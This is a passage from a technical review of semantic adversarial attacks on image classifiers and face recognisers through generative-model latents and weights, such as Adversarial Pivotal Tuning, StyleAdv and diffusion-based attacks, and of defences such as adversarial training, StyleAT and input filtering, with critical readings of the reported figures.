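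*StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses image filters to look for hidden noise. JPEG compression mostly removes fine pixel changes, so if it greatly weakens an attack, the attack probably depended on them. DiffPrivate, a diffusion-based privacy tool, was much less successful in this test, and a frequency analysis also suggested imperceptible noise alongside its visible edits. Shapira and colleagues found no clear signs of such noise in their own attack, BoundStyle, which limits the Euclidean length of a change to a StyleGAN3 latent code. BoundStyle does not edit feature maps or residuals, so this result supports only the claim that latent edits can be semantic.

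Surviving a filter is weaker evidence about what an attack depends on than failing one. StyleAdv's residual edits kept almost all their effect after JPEG compression and blurring. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, ordinary pixel noise also survived JPEG compression, but blurring removed most of its effect. Because StyleAdv's edits survived both filters, they don't simply depend on very fine noise, but they may still depend on coarser patterns.

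Frequency analysis has the same limitation. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) perturbs images through the latent space of a variational autoencoder, another type of image generator. Its changes were concentrated at low spatial frequencies, meaning they varied slowly across the picture, while pixel attacks spread further into high frequencies. But a faint blotch across a cheek is also low-frequency, even though it doesn't change the person's expression. A 64×64 map can vary through at most 32 cycles across the picture, compared with 512 for a 1024-pixel image. Later layers can turn the map's values into finer texture, but a random change to the map may still look smooth enough to pass a frequency test.

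The layer an attacker changes may matter more. In *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) perturbed the activations of BigGAN and measured how large a change would make a classifier choose a particular wrong class. They scaled the change to each activation by that activation's usual standard deviation. Five people checked that the pictures still showed the original class. As in StyleGAN, early layers controlled large shapes and late layers controlled fine texture. A higher number in the table means the classifier was harder to fool.

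| Classifier | First six layers | Middle six layers | Last six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet50 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| ResNet50 trained against noise of limited Euclidean length | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet50 trained against noise with a limit per pixel value | 29 | 22 | 102 |

Training ResNet50 against pixel noise made it 14 to 19 times harder to fool through the last layers and about five times harder through the middle layers, but roughly three times easier through the first. Late-layer changes therefore resemble pixel noise more than early-layer changes do, and the shift from coarse features to noise-like texture seems to be gradual.

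Dunn and colleagues used generated images and a different generator, so their layers do not correspond exactly to StyleGAN's, but their method would still be a good way to test GIFT and StyleAdv. If training a recogniser against pixel noise stopped the residual attack but not the latent one, that would be strong evidence that the residual attack relies on noise. The same training might or might not stop GIFT. The maps that Kang and colleagues tested are coarser than StyleAdv's, and coarser maps favour larger features, but GIFT's search can change each position separately and its segmentation term ignores texture inside a region.

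## Tuning the generator's weights to fool a classifier

CLIP2Protect tunes the generator to each portrait only to improve the likeness, then freezes the weights before its adversarial search. Adversarial Pivotal Tuning (APT), which Christensen and colleagues built on PTI, instead keeps the latent code fixed and changes the weights during the adversarial search.

The generator is StyleGAN-XL, trained on ImageNet, whose images range from crabs to airships. *StyleGAN-XL*, the paper that introduced the model, reports that it can invert and edit images well beyond portraits. Such varied photographs are still hard to reproduce from a latent code alone, so tuning the generator can help an attack on them more than an attack on aligned faces.

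### How Adversarial Pivotal Tuning works

1. Find a pivot code w0 in W, along with the noise images, as PTI does.
2. Freeze the code and the noise, and pick a wrong class c at random.
3. Tune the weights θ by gradient descent to minimise

L = L_pt + L_R + λ_CE · CE(c, f(G(w0; θ))) + λ_PG · L_PG

4. Stop when L_pt, the distance from the photograph, reaches a preset limit d.

L_pt and L_R come from PTI. L_pt keeps the picture close to the photograph, and L_R discourages changes in the images that other codes produce. The cross-entropy term CE is small when the classifier gives the wrong class c a high probability. Without CE, tuning would only improve the reconstruction.

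The last term, L_PG, uses the discriminators from StyleGAN-XL's own training, with their weights frozen:

L_PG = Σ_l log(1 − D_l(G(w0; θ)))

It is lowest when every discriminator D_l classifies the picture as real, so it penalises noise and artefacts that the other terms might allow.

Christensen and colleagues found that the optimisation was more stable when they targeted a random wrong class than when they pushed the image away from its true class. A likely reason is that the gradient towards a target class shrinks once the classifier is confident in that class, while the gradient away from the true class stays large however wrong the classifier is. But most of the 999 wrong classes look nothing like the photograph. Making the classifier mistake a crab for another kind of crab should take a smaller change than making it mistake the crab for a fire engine, so choosing the class at random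 may have weakened the attack.

The stopping rule is also unclear for cases where the pivot's reconstruction is further than d from the photograph. As written, the rule would end the attack before the first step, so presumably the tuning has to bring the picture within the limit first.

An attack takes around five minutes per image, most of it spent running the generator. The 3,000 photographs in the main test would take 250 hours if attacked one at a time, although they can be attacked in parallel. Christensen and colleagues also attacked 50,000 training images to fine-tune a classifier on them, which comes to about 174 days of computing.

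### Attack strength

The test set had three photographs from each ImageNet class. APT lowered the accuracy of PRIME-ResNet50, a classifier trained for robustness to altered images, from 77.1% to 57.7%. The pixel attack PGD lowered it to 2.4%, and SSAH, a pixel attack designed to be hard to see, lowered it to 0.7%. APT is by far the weakest of the three methods if the only goal is to cause errors. Against FAN-ViT, a transformer that handles unfamiliar photographs well, APT lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 62.0%.

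The 19.4-point fall means PRIME-ResNet50 misclassified about a quarter of the photographs it had previously classified correctly. In a separate comparison, Christensen and colleagues report a higher success rate for APT on the same classifier, 33.7%, perhaps because that test used different images or settings.

The average probability that PRIME-ResNet50 assigned to the correct class fell from 69.7% to 23.4%, a much larger drop than in accuracy, so many of the images that didn't change the prediction probably came close. This may be why APT works well in combination with pixel noise. The next table gives success rates for attacks made against PRIME-ResNet50 and then tested on two other classifiers.

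| Attack | PRIME-ResNet50, % | ViT-L16, % | RegNetX16, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT | 33.7 | 16.1 | 21.3 |
| SSAH | 80.4 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| PGD | 99.6 | 13.6 | 35.2 |
| SSAH with APT | 95.9 | 16.7 | 23.8 |
| PGD with APT | 100.0 | 32.0 | 65.3 |

APT alone transferred slightly better than PGD to ViT-L16 but clearly worse to RegNetX16. Combining the two attacks worked far better than using either alone. If they succeeded independently, the combination would fool RegNetX16 on 1 − (1 − 0.352)(1 − 0.213), or 49%, of images, but the measured rate was 65.3%. For ViT-L16, the same calculation gives about 28%, and the measured rate was 32.0%.

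A plausible explanation is that APT moves a picture towards the decision boundary and the noise then moves it across. The combination may also change the picture more. The comparison was meant to keep the perturbation size equal, but adding noise to an APT image would make a larger total change than either attack alone.

### Transfer, and what reconstruction contributes

Christensen and colleagues also tested the APT images on a wider set of classifiers. The table gives accuracy on the real photographs, the images made against PRIME-ResNet50, and those made against FAN-ViT.

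| Classifier | Real, % | Made against PRIME-ResNet50, % | Made against FAN-ViT, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME-ResNet50 | 77.1 | 57.7 | 60.1 |
| FAN-ViT | 83.6 | 70.9 | 62.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.3 | 60.9 | 59.7 |
| MAE | 87.0 | 73.8 | 62.3 |
| RegNet-1280 | 83.7 | 61.3 | 53.0 |
| data2vec | 83.5 | 70.6 | 61.6 |
| ResNeXt | 82.2 | 68.6 | 61.4 |
| ConvNeXt | 86.1 | 72.1 | 61.3 |

Christensen and colleagues conclude that the attack transfers, and accuracy did fall on every classifier. But the images made against FAN-ViT lowered FAN-ViT's own accuracy by 21.6 points and that of the other seven classifiers by an average of 22.2. This seems odd, because an attack that follows one model's gradients should normally reduce that model's accuracy the most.

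The classifiers' confidence shows the same pattern. On the images made against FAN-ViT, the average probability of the correct class fell by 17.7 points for FAN-ViT and by 19.1 for the others. On the images made against PRIME-ResNet50, it fell by 46.3 points for PRIME-ResNet50 and by only about 14 for the others. So the fooling term clearly affected PRIME-ResNet50 but had little effect specific to FAN-ViT.

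Some of the damage may therefore come from imperfect reconstruction, which would lower every classifier's accuracy whichever one the attack targeted. The seven-image test without the fooling term, in which one picture still fooled PRIME-ResNet50, is too small to show how much. Another possible explanation is that FAN-ViT has few weaknesses of its own, so an attack on it has to exploit ones that all classifiers share. Repeating the tuning on all 3,000 photographs without the fooling term, and running every classifier on the results, would separate the two explanations.

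### Fidelity and human labels

APT changes photographs much less than the two StyleGAN-XL baselines in the same study. One baseline attacks through the latent code and leaves the generator unchanged. The other inverts the photograph and adds adversarial noise to the pixels of the reconstruction. The user studies had 25 participants and used 40 photographs and their attacked versions. Different people labelled the originals and the attacked versions.

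| Images | FID from the source photographs | Class named correctly, % |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | | 95.0 |
| APT | 19.87 | 90.0 |
| Latent-only attack | 50.94 | 12.5 |
| Pixel attack on reconstructions | 63.63 | 42.5 |

The latent-only attack has a better FID than the pixel attack, but people named the right class for its images less than a third as often. FID can stay low even when an image's apparent class changes, because it does not compare each image with its source.

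FID scores also depend on the number of images. APT scored 6.62 instead of 19.87 when 43,000 training images were compared with their attacked versions. A set of 3,000 real validation photographs scored 25.99 against 3,000 training photographs, while the APT images scored 23.72 against the same training photographs. The paper describes the APT score as slightly higher than the score for real images, but the published figure is lower. Either way, the attacked images resemble the training set about as closely as real ones do.

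The gap between 95% and 90% is only two of the 40 images, too few to tell whether APT makes the class harder to recognise. The gaps between APT and the two baselines are far too large to be due to chance.

The 90% also includes images that did not fool the classifier. In a second test, participants saw the real photograph and its class, and then judged whether the attacked version still belonged to that class. Christensen and colleagues cross-tabulated the majority answers with the classifier's response:

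| | Classifier's answer unchanged | Classifier's answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| People: same class | 25 | 13 |
| People: different class | 1 | 1 |

Of the 40 images, 14 changed the classifier's answer, and people still saw the original class in 13 of those. These 13, or 32.5% of the 40, are the successful adversarial examples. Participants had just seen the original, so the test was easier than naming the class from scratch. They rated the realism of the attacked images at an average of 3.55 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is good but does not make the images indistinguishable from photographs.

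### What the ablation shows about the generator

For seven photographs, Christensen and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time and measured the CLIP similarity between each result and its original photograph.

| Version | CLIP similarity, % |
|---|---|
| Full method | 91.6 |
| No fooling term | 92.9 |
| No reconstruction terms | 87.1 |
| No discriminator term | 71.0 |
| Generator frozen, latent code optimised instead | 63.9 |

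Tuning the weights instead of the code raised similarity by almost 28 points. The version without reconstruction terms is evidence that inversion error doesn't explain this gap, even though tuning can repair the reconstruction and a frozen generator can't. Nothing in that version's loss refers to the photograph, so after the pivot step it could get closer to the photograph only by chance. Its score of 87.1 suggests that the unedited reconstructions were already about that similar or better. If the frozen version started from the same pivots, most of its drop in similarity came from the adversarial edit.

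Tuning the weights instead of the latent code makes sense for a generator that covers a thousand classes. The code determines what the picture shows, so optimising it towards a wrong class can change the subject. If the code is frozen, the error has to come from the weights, and the code still describes roughly the original scene. In a StyleGAN trained only on portraits, a latent edit can at worst produce a different person, so tuning the weights would probably have a smaller advantage.

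The comparison leaves out a third option, tuning the generator for likeness first and then searching the latent code, as CLIP2Protect does. On ImageNet, this method would still start from an accurate image, but the search could change the image's subject.

### The distance limit

A larger d lets the attack change the image more but preserves less of the original. Christensen and colleagues chose 0.2 because they found that it avoided changing the class, although people in the user study saw a different class in two of the 40 images. In their examples at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, higher limits allowed bolder edits, such as removing a butterfly's antennae, but the images also lost detail because the reconstruction became worse.

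That second effect is wasteful because blurring a wing uses up part of the distance without necessarily helping to fool the classifier. L_pt adds up all departures from the photograph, whether they come from useful edits or poor reconstruction.

A looser limit also gives more varied results. Across five runs per photograph with different random seeds, the average perceptual distance between the results was 0.15 at a limit of 0.1, 0.2 at a limit of 0.2, and 0.4 at a limit of 0.4. This variety is useful for robustness testing because each run may expose a different weakness. However, the examples at each limit are images without success rates, so we can't tell how much stronger the attack becomes as the allowed distance increases.

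### Whether the edit is still on the generator's manifold

The set of images that a generator can produce is often called its manifold. An attack through the latent code stays on the manifold by construction. Roich and colleagues describe pivotal tuning as a way to "augment the manifold to include the image" rather than project the photograph onto it. When the loss also rewards fooling a classifier, tuning can add an adversarial image in the same way, so the fact that a generator produced a picture is then weak evidence that the picture is natural.

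The derivatives show how much freedom this gives. Let J_θ be the matrix of derivatives of every pixel value with respect to every weight, and η the step size. One small step of gradient descent on the weights changes the image by about

Δx = −η · J_θ J_θᵀ · ∇_x L

For a step on the latent code, J_G replaces J_θ. In W, the matrix J_G J_Gᵀ has a rank of at most 512, so the step can change the image in at most 512 independent directions, out of 196,608 for a 256×256 colour image.

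StyleGAN2 has about 30 million weights, more than 150 for every pixel value in such an image, and a large ImageNet generator also has plenty. J_θ J_θᵀ can therefore have full or nearly full rank, so some change to the weights could produce almost any small change to the picture, including static.

Tuning still favours some patterns over others. Patterns that many weights can produce together have large eigenvalues in J_θ J_θᵀ and grow quickly, while patterns that are hard for the network to produce grow slowly. Suppose that a change in the shape of a car has an eigenvalue of 100 and a patch of static has an eigenvalue of 1, and that the classifier's gradient favours both equally and the reconstruction loss penalises both equally. By the time the shape has made 86% of its eventual change, the static has made only 2%. After 50 times as many steps, the shape has finished changing and the static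 has reached 63%. Short tuning therefore favours coherent edits, but noise builds up as tuning continues.

The ablation fits this account. Without the discriminators, similarity fell to 71.0% even with the reconstruction loss in place, so changing the picture through the generator's weights did not by itself keep it natural. The discriminators are an imperfect safeguard. The tuning could fool them too, because they are frozen neural networks and it follows their gradients as well as the classifier's.

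*What makes fake images detectable?* (2020) tuned a Progressive GAN to evade a classifier that detected generated faces. The pictures changed little, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to below 65%. A new classifier trained on the tuned generator's output recovered much of the accuracy, so detectable artefacts remained. They were mostly gone from the backgrounds, but textured regions such as hair still showed that the images were fake.

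Some of APT's edits are clearly semantic, such as removing a mantis's eye, changing the type of a racing car and recolouring a crab's tail. Against FAN-ViT, texture and spatial changes were more common. One image that fooled FAN-ViT had no clear manipulation, so it may depend on something closer to pixel noise.

A direct test would be to invert the attacked images into the original, untuned generator. If the reconstructions still fooled the classifier, the learned manifold would also contain images that cause the error. The inversion would have to be accurate, because a poor reconstruction could also remove a semantic edit.

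### Tuning for one image or for many

APT produces a separate generator for every photograph. That generator has little further use, because the locality regulariser keeps its output normal at other codes, so one can't sample new adversarial images from it. The edit is also spread over millions of weights. APT therefore gives only the finished picture, whereas a style-channel attack that fools a classifier by widening a smile also gives a direction that an experimenter can name and try on other portraits.

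Earlier work tuned a generator once so that it could then produce any number of adversarial images. *Customizing an Adversarial Example Generator with Class-Conditional GANs* (2018) adapted a trained generator in a few epochs. In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019), Dunn, Pouget and colleagues scaled this up to ImageNet. They continued training BigGAN with an added reward for fooling a classifier, and within 40 gradient steps, over 99% of BigGAN's images fooled the classifier.

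Image quality fell severely when the attack aimed at a particular wrong class. After roughly 100 steps, the classifier assigned more than 10% of pictures to the target class, but the Inception Score, which rates a set of generated images for clarity and variety, typically fell from 70 to 12. None of these pictures started from a photograph, so there was no source image to preserve.

Dunn and colleagues also measured the conflict between realism and fooling the classifier. When they trained a generator from scratch on both goals, the two gradients came to point in nearly opposite directions. Starting from a trained generator reduced the conflict considerably. They applied the fooling loss on only a random share of the training steps, because otherwise almost every picture fooled the classifier but looked unrealistic. In APT, the pivot and the reconstruction loss give the tuning a similarly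 realistic starting point.

More recent weight-tuning attacks use diffusion models. Beerens and Higham (2025), in *Embedding Hidden Adversarial Capabilities in Pre-Trained Diffusion Models*, tuned Stable Diffusion once per class, so that a prompt such as "Photo of a tench" produces pictures that a classifier mislabels. They kept the weights within a Euclidean distance of 0.05 from the originals. The classifier's accuracy fell from 90% to 3% on tench, but only from 100% to 98% on French horn. Average accuracy over the ten target classes fell from 83% to 58%, while accuracy on non-target classes changed little.

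A fixed weight distance therefore gives little control over the strength of the attack and does not guarantee that the pictures stay similar. When the tuning targeted tench, the FID between the tuned and original models' pictures was 90, compared with 30 to 48 for other target classes. Beerens and Higham describe the results as visually indistinguishable from the originals, but they relied on inspection and metrics and collected no labels from independent viewers.

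*Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) takes a middle course between one photograph and a whole class. It fine-tunes a diffusion model on several images of a concept, then generates adversarial pictures of that concept. This gives up exact reconstruction of any single photograph to get new views of the same subject.

### Separating likeness from the attack

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, argue against optimising likeness and attack strength together, which is the approach APT takes. When they combined the two goals in one loss, optimisation could increase attack success by reducing likeness. Raising the weight on likeness improved SSIM but lowered the success rate.

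The APA attack first tunes a diffusion model to preserve the photograph, with no loss term for fooling a classifier. Tuning all the weights to one image risks damaging what the model has learned, so APA uses LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction made of two thin matrices. The second stage freezes this correction and changes the latent code to fool the classifier. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, APA fooled the other nine classifiers 88.0% of the time on average, at an LPIPS of 0.23. ACA, an earlier attack that searches the latent code without any tuning, reached 59.5% at an LPIPS of 0.37.

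The tuning does not explain APA's higher success rate. With the two additions that improve transfer switched off, and the same approximate gradient as ACA, APA succeeded only 48.3% of the time. Tuning seems to have kept the image closer to the photograph but weakened the attack, and the other additions then more than made up for the lost strength.

Jiang and colleagues also report the baseline missing from APT. The classifiers misclassified 6.8% of the original photographs and 7.6% of the tuned but unattacked reconstructions. Reconstruction therefore adds less than one percentage point to the final error rate, so nearly all of APA's success comes from the attack.

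Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023) compared weights and latents more directly in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks via Diffusion Models*. They used 500 portraits to attack a classifier trained to recognise 307 people, keeping the loss the same and changing only what the optimiser could adjust. In the black-box setting, they followed a surrogate's gradients for as long as the victim classifier's output stayed correct.

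| What changes | White-box success, % | White-box FID | Black-box success, % | Black-box FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent | 100.0 | 37.93 | 59.18 | 114.99 |
| Weights | 99.2 | 36.61 | 100.0 | 96.88 |
| Both | 99.4 | 36.66 | 100.0 | 94.36 |

Whether the attack changed the generator's weights or the latent code made little difference when it had the victim classifier's gradients. Without them, changing the weights succeeded more often, damaged the images less, and took 67 seconds per image instead of 206. But every black-box FID score is poor compared with the unedited photographs' 30.67, so the attacks with perfect success rates had changed the pictures a great deal. Changing the latent code as well as the weights brought almost no further benefit.

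The near tie in the white-box setting may not carry over to StyleGAN. A diffusion latent in this experiment has as many values as the image, so a latent attack can already change almost anything. In StyleGAN, tuning millions of weights instead of a 512-number code adds much more freedom, which is consistent with the large gap in the APT ablation.

Many newer diffusion attacks avoid tuning. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes several that steer the model with a classifier's gradient while it generates the picture, including one that needs no training. These attacks save the minutes that APT takes on each photograph, but they can't correct the generator where it fails to reproduce the source.

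## Defences against latent and style edits

The most direct defence is to train the classifier on the attacker's own images. Write ψ for the classifier's weights, y_i for the true label of training image i, and ℓ for the training loss, which is high when the classifier is wrong. Adversarial training on latent edits then looks for

min_ψ Σ_i max_{‖δ_i‖ ≤ η} ℓ( f_ψ(G(w_i + δ_i)), y_i )

The inner maximization is the attack. It searches for the change δ_i to the image's code, of size at most η, that makes the classifier most wrong. The outer minimization adjusts the weights so that the classifier classifies even these images correctly. Solving either problem exactly is impractical, so training alternates between a few attack steps against the current weights and one weight update. The attack has to run again after each update, because edits that fooled the classifier before the update may no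 longer work.

The formula keeps y_i fixed, which is correct only if no edit within the limit changes the image's true class. If some edits do, the classifier learns wrong labels.

### Training on pixel and latent attacks together

Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, compared this kind of training with the older kind that uses pixel noise. They trained a StyleGAN on 69,480 photographs from ten broad ImageNet categories, inverted each photograph into W, and used the reconstructions as their dataset. Inversion error therefore can't count as attack success, because the accuracy before the attack already includes it. Their combined method, Dual Manifold Adversarial Training, adds two maxima for each image:

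min_ψ Σ_i [ max_{‖p‖ ≤ ε} ℓ( f_ψ(G(w_i) + p), y_i ) + max_{‖δ‖ ≤ η} ℓ( f_ψ(G(w_i + δ)), y_i ) ]

Here p changes the pixels by at most 4 levels on the 0–255 scale, and δ changes each latent value by at most 0.02. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 classifiers on 7,200 test images. The attacks took 50 steps and followed the gradients of the trained classifier, so they were adapted to the defence.

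| Training | No attack, % | Pixel attack, % | Latent attack, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Pixel attacks | 73.31 | 38.88 | 7.23 |
| Latent attacks | 78.10 | 0.25 | 27.53 |
| Both | 77.96 | 37.86 | 20.53 |

Training on only latent edits or only pixel noise gave little or no protection against the other attack. Training on both kept nearly all the resistance to pixel noise but did seven points worse against latent edits than training on latent edits alone. That loss may be avoidable, since combined training with TRADES, a method that penalises changes in the classifier's prediction, reached 26.82% against latent edits and 42.57% against pixel noise.

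Latent training also raised accuracy on unattacked images, whereas pixel training lowered it slightly. The combined classifier resisted some attacks that were not used in its training, such as adversarial fog, where its accuracy was 31.8%, compared with 19.8% after pixel training alone. But under attack, even the classifier trained only on latent attacks misclassified about 65% of the images it had previously classified correctly.

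Some of those losses may come from edited images that no longer show their labelled class. In a user study by Christensen and colleagues, people seldom named the right class for images made with Lin and colleagues' latent-only attack. Christensen and colleagues used a different generator and perhaps larger edits, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it suggests that people should label a sample of the edited images before they are used for training.

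### Generative adversarial training

Poursaeed and colleagues trained classifiers on equal numbers of clean images and StyleGAN images with adversarial style or noise values. They edited pairs of neighbouring layers separately to get a mixture of coarse and fine changes. They used only images that fooled the classifier within ten steps, because longer attacks tended to produce unrealistic pictures.

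On ten kinds of scene, accuracy rose from 0% to 78.4% under attack and from 88.9% to 89.5% on clean images. For a gender classifier, it rose from 0% to 83.6% under attack and from 95.7% to 96.2% on clean images. The paper leaves unclear whether the attack followed the new classifier's gradients or reused images that had fooled the old one, which would be a much easier test. The gender result also depends on the labels, since some of those edits seemed to change the person's apparent gender.

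The scene classifier also did fairly well against four attacks it was not trained on: pixel noise, spatial distortion, recolouring and a perceptual attack. It averaged 42.1%, while the next best method, which trains on perceptual attacks, averaged about 37%. A classifier trained on pixel noise scored only 6.3% against the style and noise edits.

Training on generated images can lower clean accuracy. When Poursaeed and colleagues trained on images from the earlier latent search by Song and colleagues, accuracy on clean digits and faces fell by 1.1 to 1.4 points. Poursaeed's group thinks Song's search produces less realistic images because it requires two classifiers to disagree about each one.

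### Why ZOOM's training gained so much and APT's so little

Luo and colleagues used ZOOM, which searches over a few named attributes, to train the classifiers they had diagnosed with it. At each iteration, ZOOM edits a new batch of generated faces to fool the current classifier, which then trains on the edited faces and CelebA photographs. They then measured flip resistance, the share of 10,000 images whose classification did not change after editing.

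| Classifier | Measure | Before, % | After, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent age | Resistance after 25 steps | 19.54 | 97.36 |
| Apparent age | Resistance after 100 steps | 9.04 | 95.65 |
| Apparent age | Accuracy on CelebA | 86.10 | 86.29 |
| Big lips | Resistance after 25 steps | 14.12 | 99.19 |
| Big lips | Resistance after 100 steps | 5.93 | 88.91 |
| Big lips | Accuracy on CelebA | 74.36 | 75.39 |

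ZOOM appears to have run a new attack on each trained classifier, so the test was adapted to the defence. Flip resistance for big lips fell by ten points between 25 and 100 search steps, and a longer search might lower it further. Flip resistance also measures consistency rather than accuracy. The training labels are the classifier's own initial predictions, so training on a face it misclassified at the start reinforces the error.

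Christensen and colleagues tried something similar with APT, which tunes the generator's weights. They fine-tuned PRIME-ResNet50 on their 50,000 attacked training photographs and then attacked the new classifier. Accuracy under attack rose from 57.7% to 60.2%, a gain of 75 of the 3,000 test images. APT had lowered the original classifier's accuracy by 19.4 points, so fine-tuning recovered about an eighth of the loss.

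The number of directions open to the attacker probably explains a good part of the difference. Let g be the gradient of the classifier's margin with respect to the style values, and Pg the part of g that lies along the attacker's directions. A small edit of length r can lower the margin by at most about r · ‖Pg‖, so training only has to make Pg small. If g were spread evenly over all 9,088 style values, eight random directions would contain less than 0.1% of its squared length. Training could make the classifier ignore those eight directions and leave it almost as sensitive to all the others. Directions for beards and smiles aren't random and probably contain more of the gradient, but the classifier may still be weak against edits in directions it wasn't trained on. UMO would be a good test of this because it searches all the style values.

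APT gives the attacker far more freedom than ZOOM does, so a classifier that learns to resist one set of APT's edits is still vulnerable to many others. ZOOM's classifiers also make binary decisions about aligned faces, while an ImageNet classifier covers many kinds of subject and can mistake an image for any of 999 wrong classes.

The training procedure may matter as much as either of these. ZOOM made new attacks as the classifier changed, but Christensen and colleagues made their images once and then fine-tuned on that fixed set. In their study, fine-tuning on images from the pixel attack PGD raised accuracy against PGD only from 2.4% to 3.0%, whereas Lin and colleagues, who repeated the attack throughout training, raised it from 0% to 38.9%. The two studies used different datasets, and the attacks may have differed in strength. Still, if fine-tuning on a fixed set barely helped against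 a pixel attack that others can partly defend against, its small gain against APT is weak evidence that APT is hard to defend against. Repeating APT during training would test this, but at five minutes per image it would be extremely slow.

Fine-tuning on PGD images also lowered accuracy against APT, from 57.7% to 51.2%. This agrees with Dunn and colleagues' finding that training against pixel noise can make a classifier easier to fool through a generator's early layers.

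### StyleAT: training a face recogniser

StyleAT, a 2026 defence by Shapira and colleagues, repeatedly attacks a face recogniser during training. To reduce computation, their BoundStyle attack takes only three steps in StyleGAN3's latent space during training, compared with 30 in testing. Each batch contains clean photographs, faces edited by BoundStyle, and the same edited faces with adversarial pixel noise added. The loss is lower when the recogniser places two photographs of one person closer together than either is to the most similar stranger in the batch.

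Inverting 52,269 pairs of training photographs and tuning the generator to them took about nine GPU-days. Training each recogniser then took up to four days on eight GPUs.

In the next table, β is the maximum Euclidean length allowed for the latent edit. The first four result columns give the percentage of genuine pairs that a ResNet recogniser still matched, with its threshold set to accept 1% of non-matching pairs. BoundStyle had full access to the recogniser in each case. The last column shows how often people judged a pair from the two datasets to show the same person.

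| β | LFW, undefended | LFW, StyleAT | VGG-Face, undefended | VGG-Face, StyleAT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.1 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | about 85 |
| 1 | 93.5 | 97.7 | 84.0 | 88.5 | 64.8 |
| 1.5 | 83.8 | 91.7 | 72.4 | 81.4 | 57.3 |
| 2 | 70.8 | 84.3 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 48.2 |
| 3 | 39.5 | 50.7 | 34.6 | 35.3 | 33.2 |

StyleAT helped at every edit size without lowering accuracy on clean photographs, but the gain almost disappeared at the largest size on VGG-Face. The tests used only 216 pairs from LFW and 156 from VGG-Face, so differences of a point or two mean little.

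At β = 2, people recognised the sitter less than half the time, and at β = 3 only a third of the time, so a recogniser that rejects the match may be giving the answer most people would give. StyleAT nevertheless trains at β = 3 with the original identity as the label, which could make the recogniser too willing to match different people. Shapira and colleagues set the threshold on ordinary non-matching pairs, which guards against false matches between ordinary photographs, but they did not test impersonation. The results at β = 1 are a better measure of robustness because people could still usually recognise the sitter.

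Defences look more effective when tested against attacks that do not account for them. When BoundStyle used the undefended recogniser's gradients, StyleAT improved the match rate by up to 33 points. When it used the defended recogniser's own gradients, the largest gain across both datasets and both recognisers tested was about 15 points.

StyleAT also improved results against DiffPrivate, a diffusion-based attack not used in its training. On LFW, the match rate at DiffPrivate's largest setting rose from 33.8% to 47.2%, even though the attack had access to the defended recogniser. About nine points of that gain came from the pixel noise in training. The noise changed results against BoundStyle by only about one point in either direction.

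Retraining is a lasting problem for someone using these edits to protect a portrait, because the operator of a recogniser can train a new model years later and run it on pictures already posted, which can't be changed.

### Blurring, compression and added noise

Filtering the input takes much less compute than retraining. Filters can work against pixel noise but have little effect on a visible change in the face, and a blur strong enough to hide that change would also remove the information needed for recognition.

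Le and Carlsson tried six filters on StyleAdv's images: JPEG compression, Gaussian blur, random noise, spatial smoothing, total variation minimisation (flattening small fluctuations) and feature squeezing (reducing the number of colour levels). They used a recogniser to measure the distance between each protected portrait and the original. For the residual attack, the average distance was 0.42 with no filter, 0.41 after compression and 0.43 after added noise. The latent attack's distances also hardly changed, and were about 0.30 after compression and 0.32 after added noise.

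The filters didn't undo the edits, but those distances are surprisingly short. If the filter test used one of StyleAdv's usual stopping thresholds, the lowest of which is 0.36, the average latent edit would have failed to hide the sitter even before filtering. The test therefore shows only that the change in the embedding survives filtering, not that the protection does.

Shapira and colleagues found much the same for BoundStyle. The best filter raised the match rate by 6 points against BoundStyle and by up to 31.5 points against DiffPrivate, which seems to rely partly on pixel noise.

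None of these attacks was adapted to the filters. An attacker who expects a filter T can include it in the search and follow the gradient of f(T(G(w))) instead of f(G(w)). GIFT already does something like this when it randomly resizes its images or adds noise to them. The filters did little even without such adaptation, so they would probably do even less with it.

Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. That answer is mathematically guaranteed not to change if the Euclidean length of the pixel change is below a certain limit. Poursaeed and colleagues tested one such classifier on StyleGAN images. Its accuracy was 63.1% on clean images, 37.8% after noise edits and 21.7% after style edits. They stopped each attack as soon as it fooled the model, and say that continuing would have made the attack stronger. The guarantee still holds,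 but a change of colour or pose can easily exceed the limit.

### What StyleAdv's retraining test measured

Le and Carlsson also tested StyleAdv against a recogniser retrained on protected images. For each of 20 people in a set of 530, they edited 70% of the person's training photographs, trained the recogniser on these and everyone else's photographs, and measured how often it failed to identify unedited photographs of that person. They averaged the results over the 20 people.

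| Protection | Error, original feature extractor, % | Error, retrained feature extractor, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Fawkes | 61.7 | 6.4 |
| SemanticAdv | 95.1 | 27.6 |
| StyleAdv, residual | 98.8 | 23.0 |
| StyleAdv, latent | 99.7 | 35.9 |

Retraining removed all of the protection from the pixel-based tool Fawkes and most of it from the others. StyleAdv's latent edits did best, with an error rate of 35.9%, but the system still identified the person in nearly two-thirds of cases.

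This experiment measures poisoning, where edited training photographs cause a system to learn the wrong face. StyleAdv's main purpose is evasion, where a trained system fails to match an edited portrait. Testing evasion would require running the retrained recogniser on new edited portraits, as Shapira and colleagues did with their own attack. Some of the remaining errors may also come from inversion, because StyleAdv's latent attack starts from e4e reconstructions, which lose much of the sitter's identity. Training on unedited reconstructions might therefore have raised the error rate too.

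### Projecting an image back onto the generator's manifold

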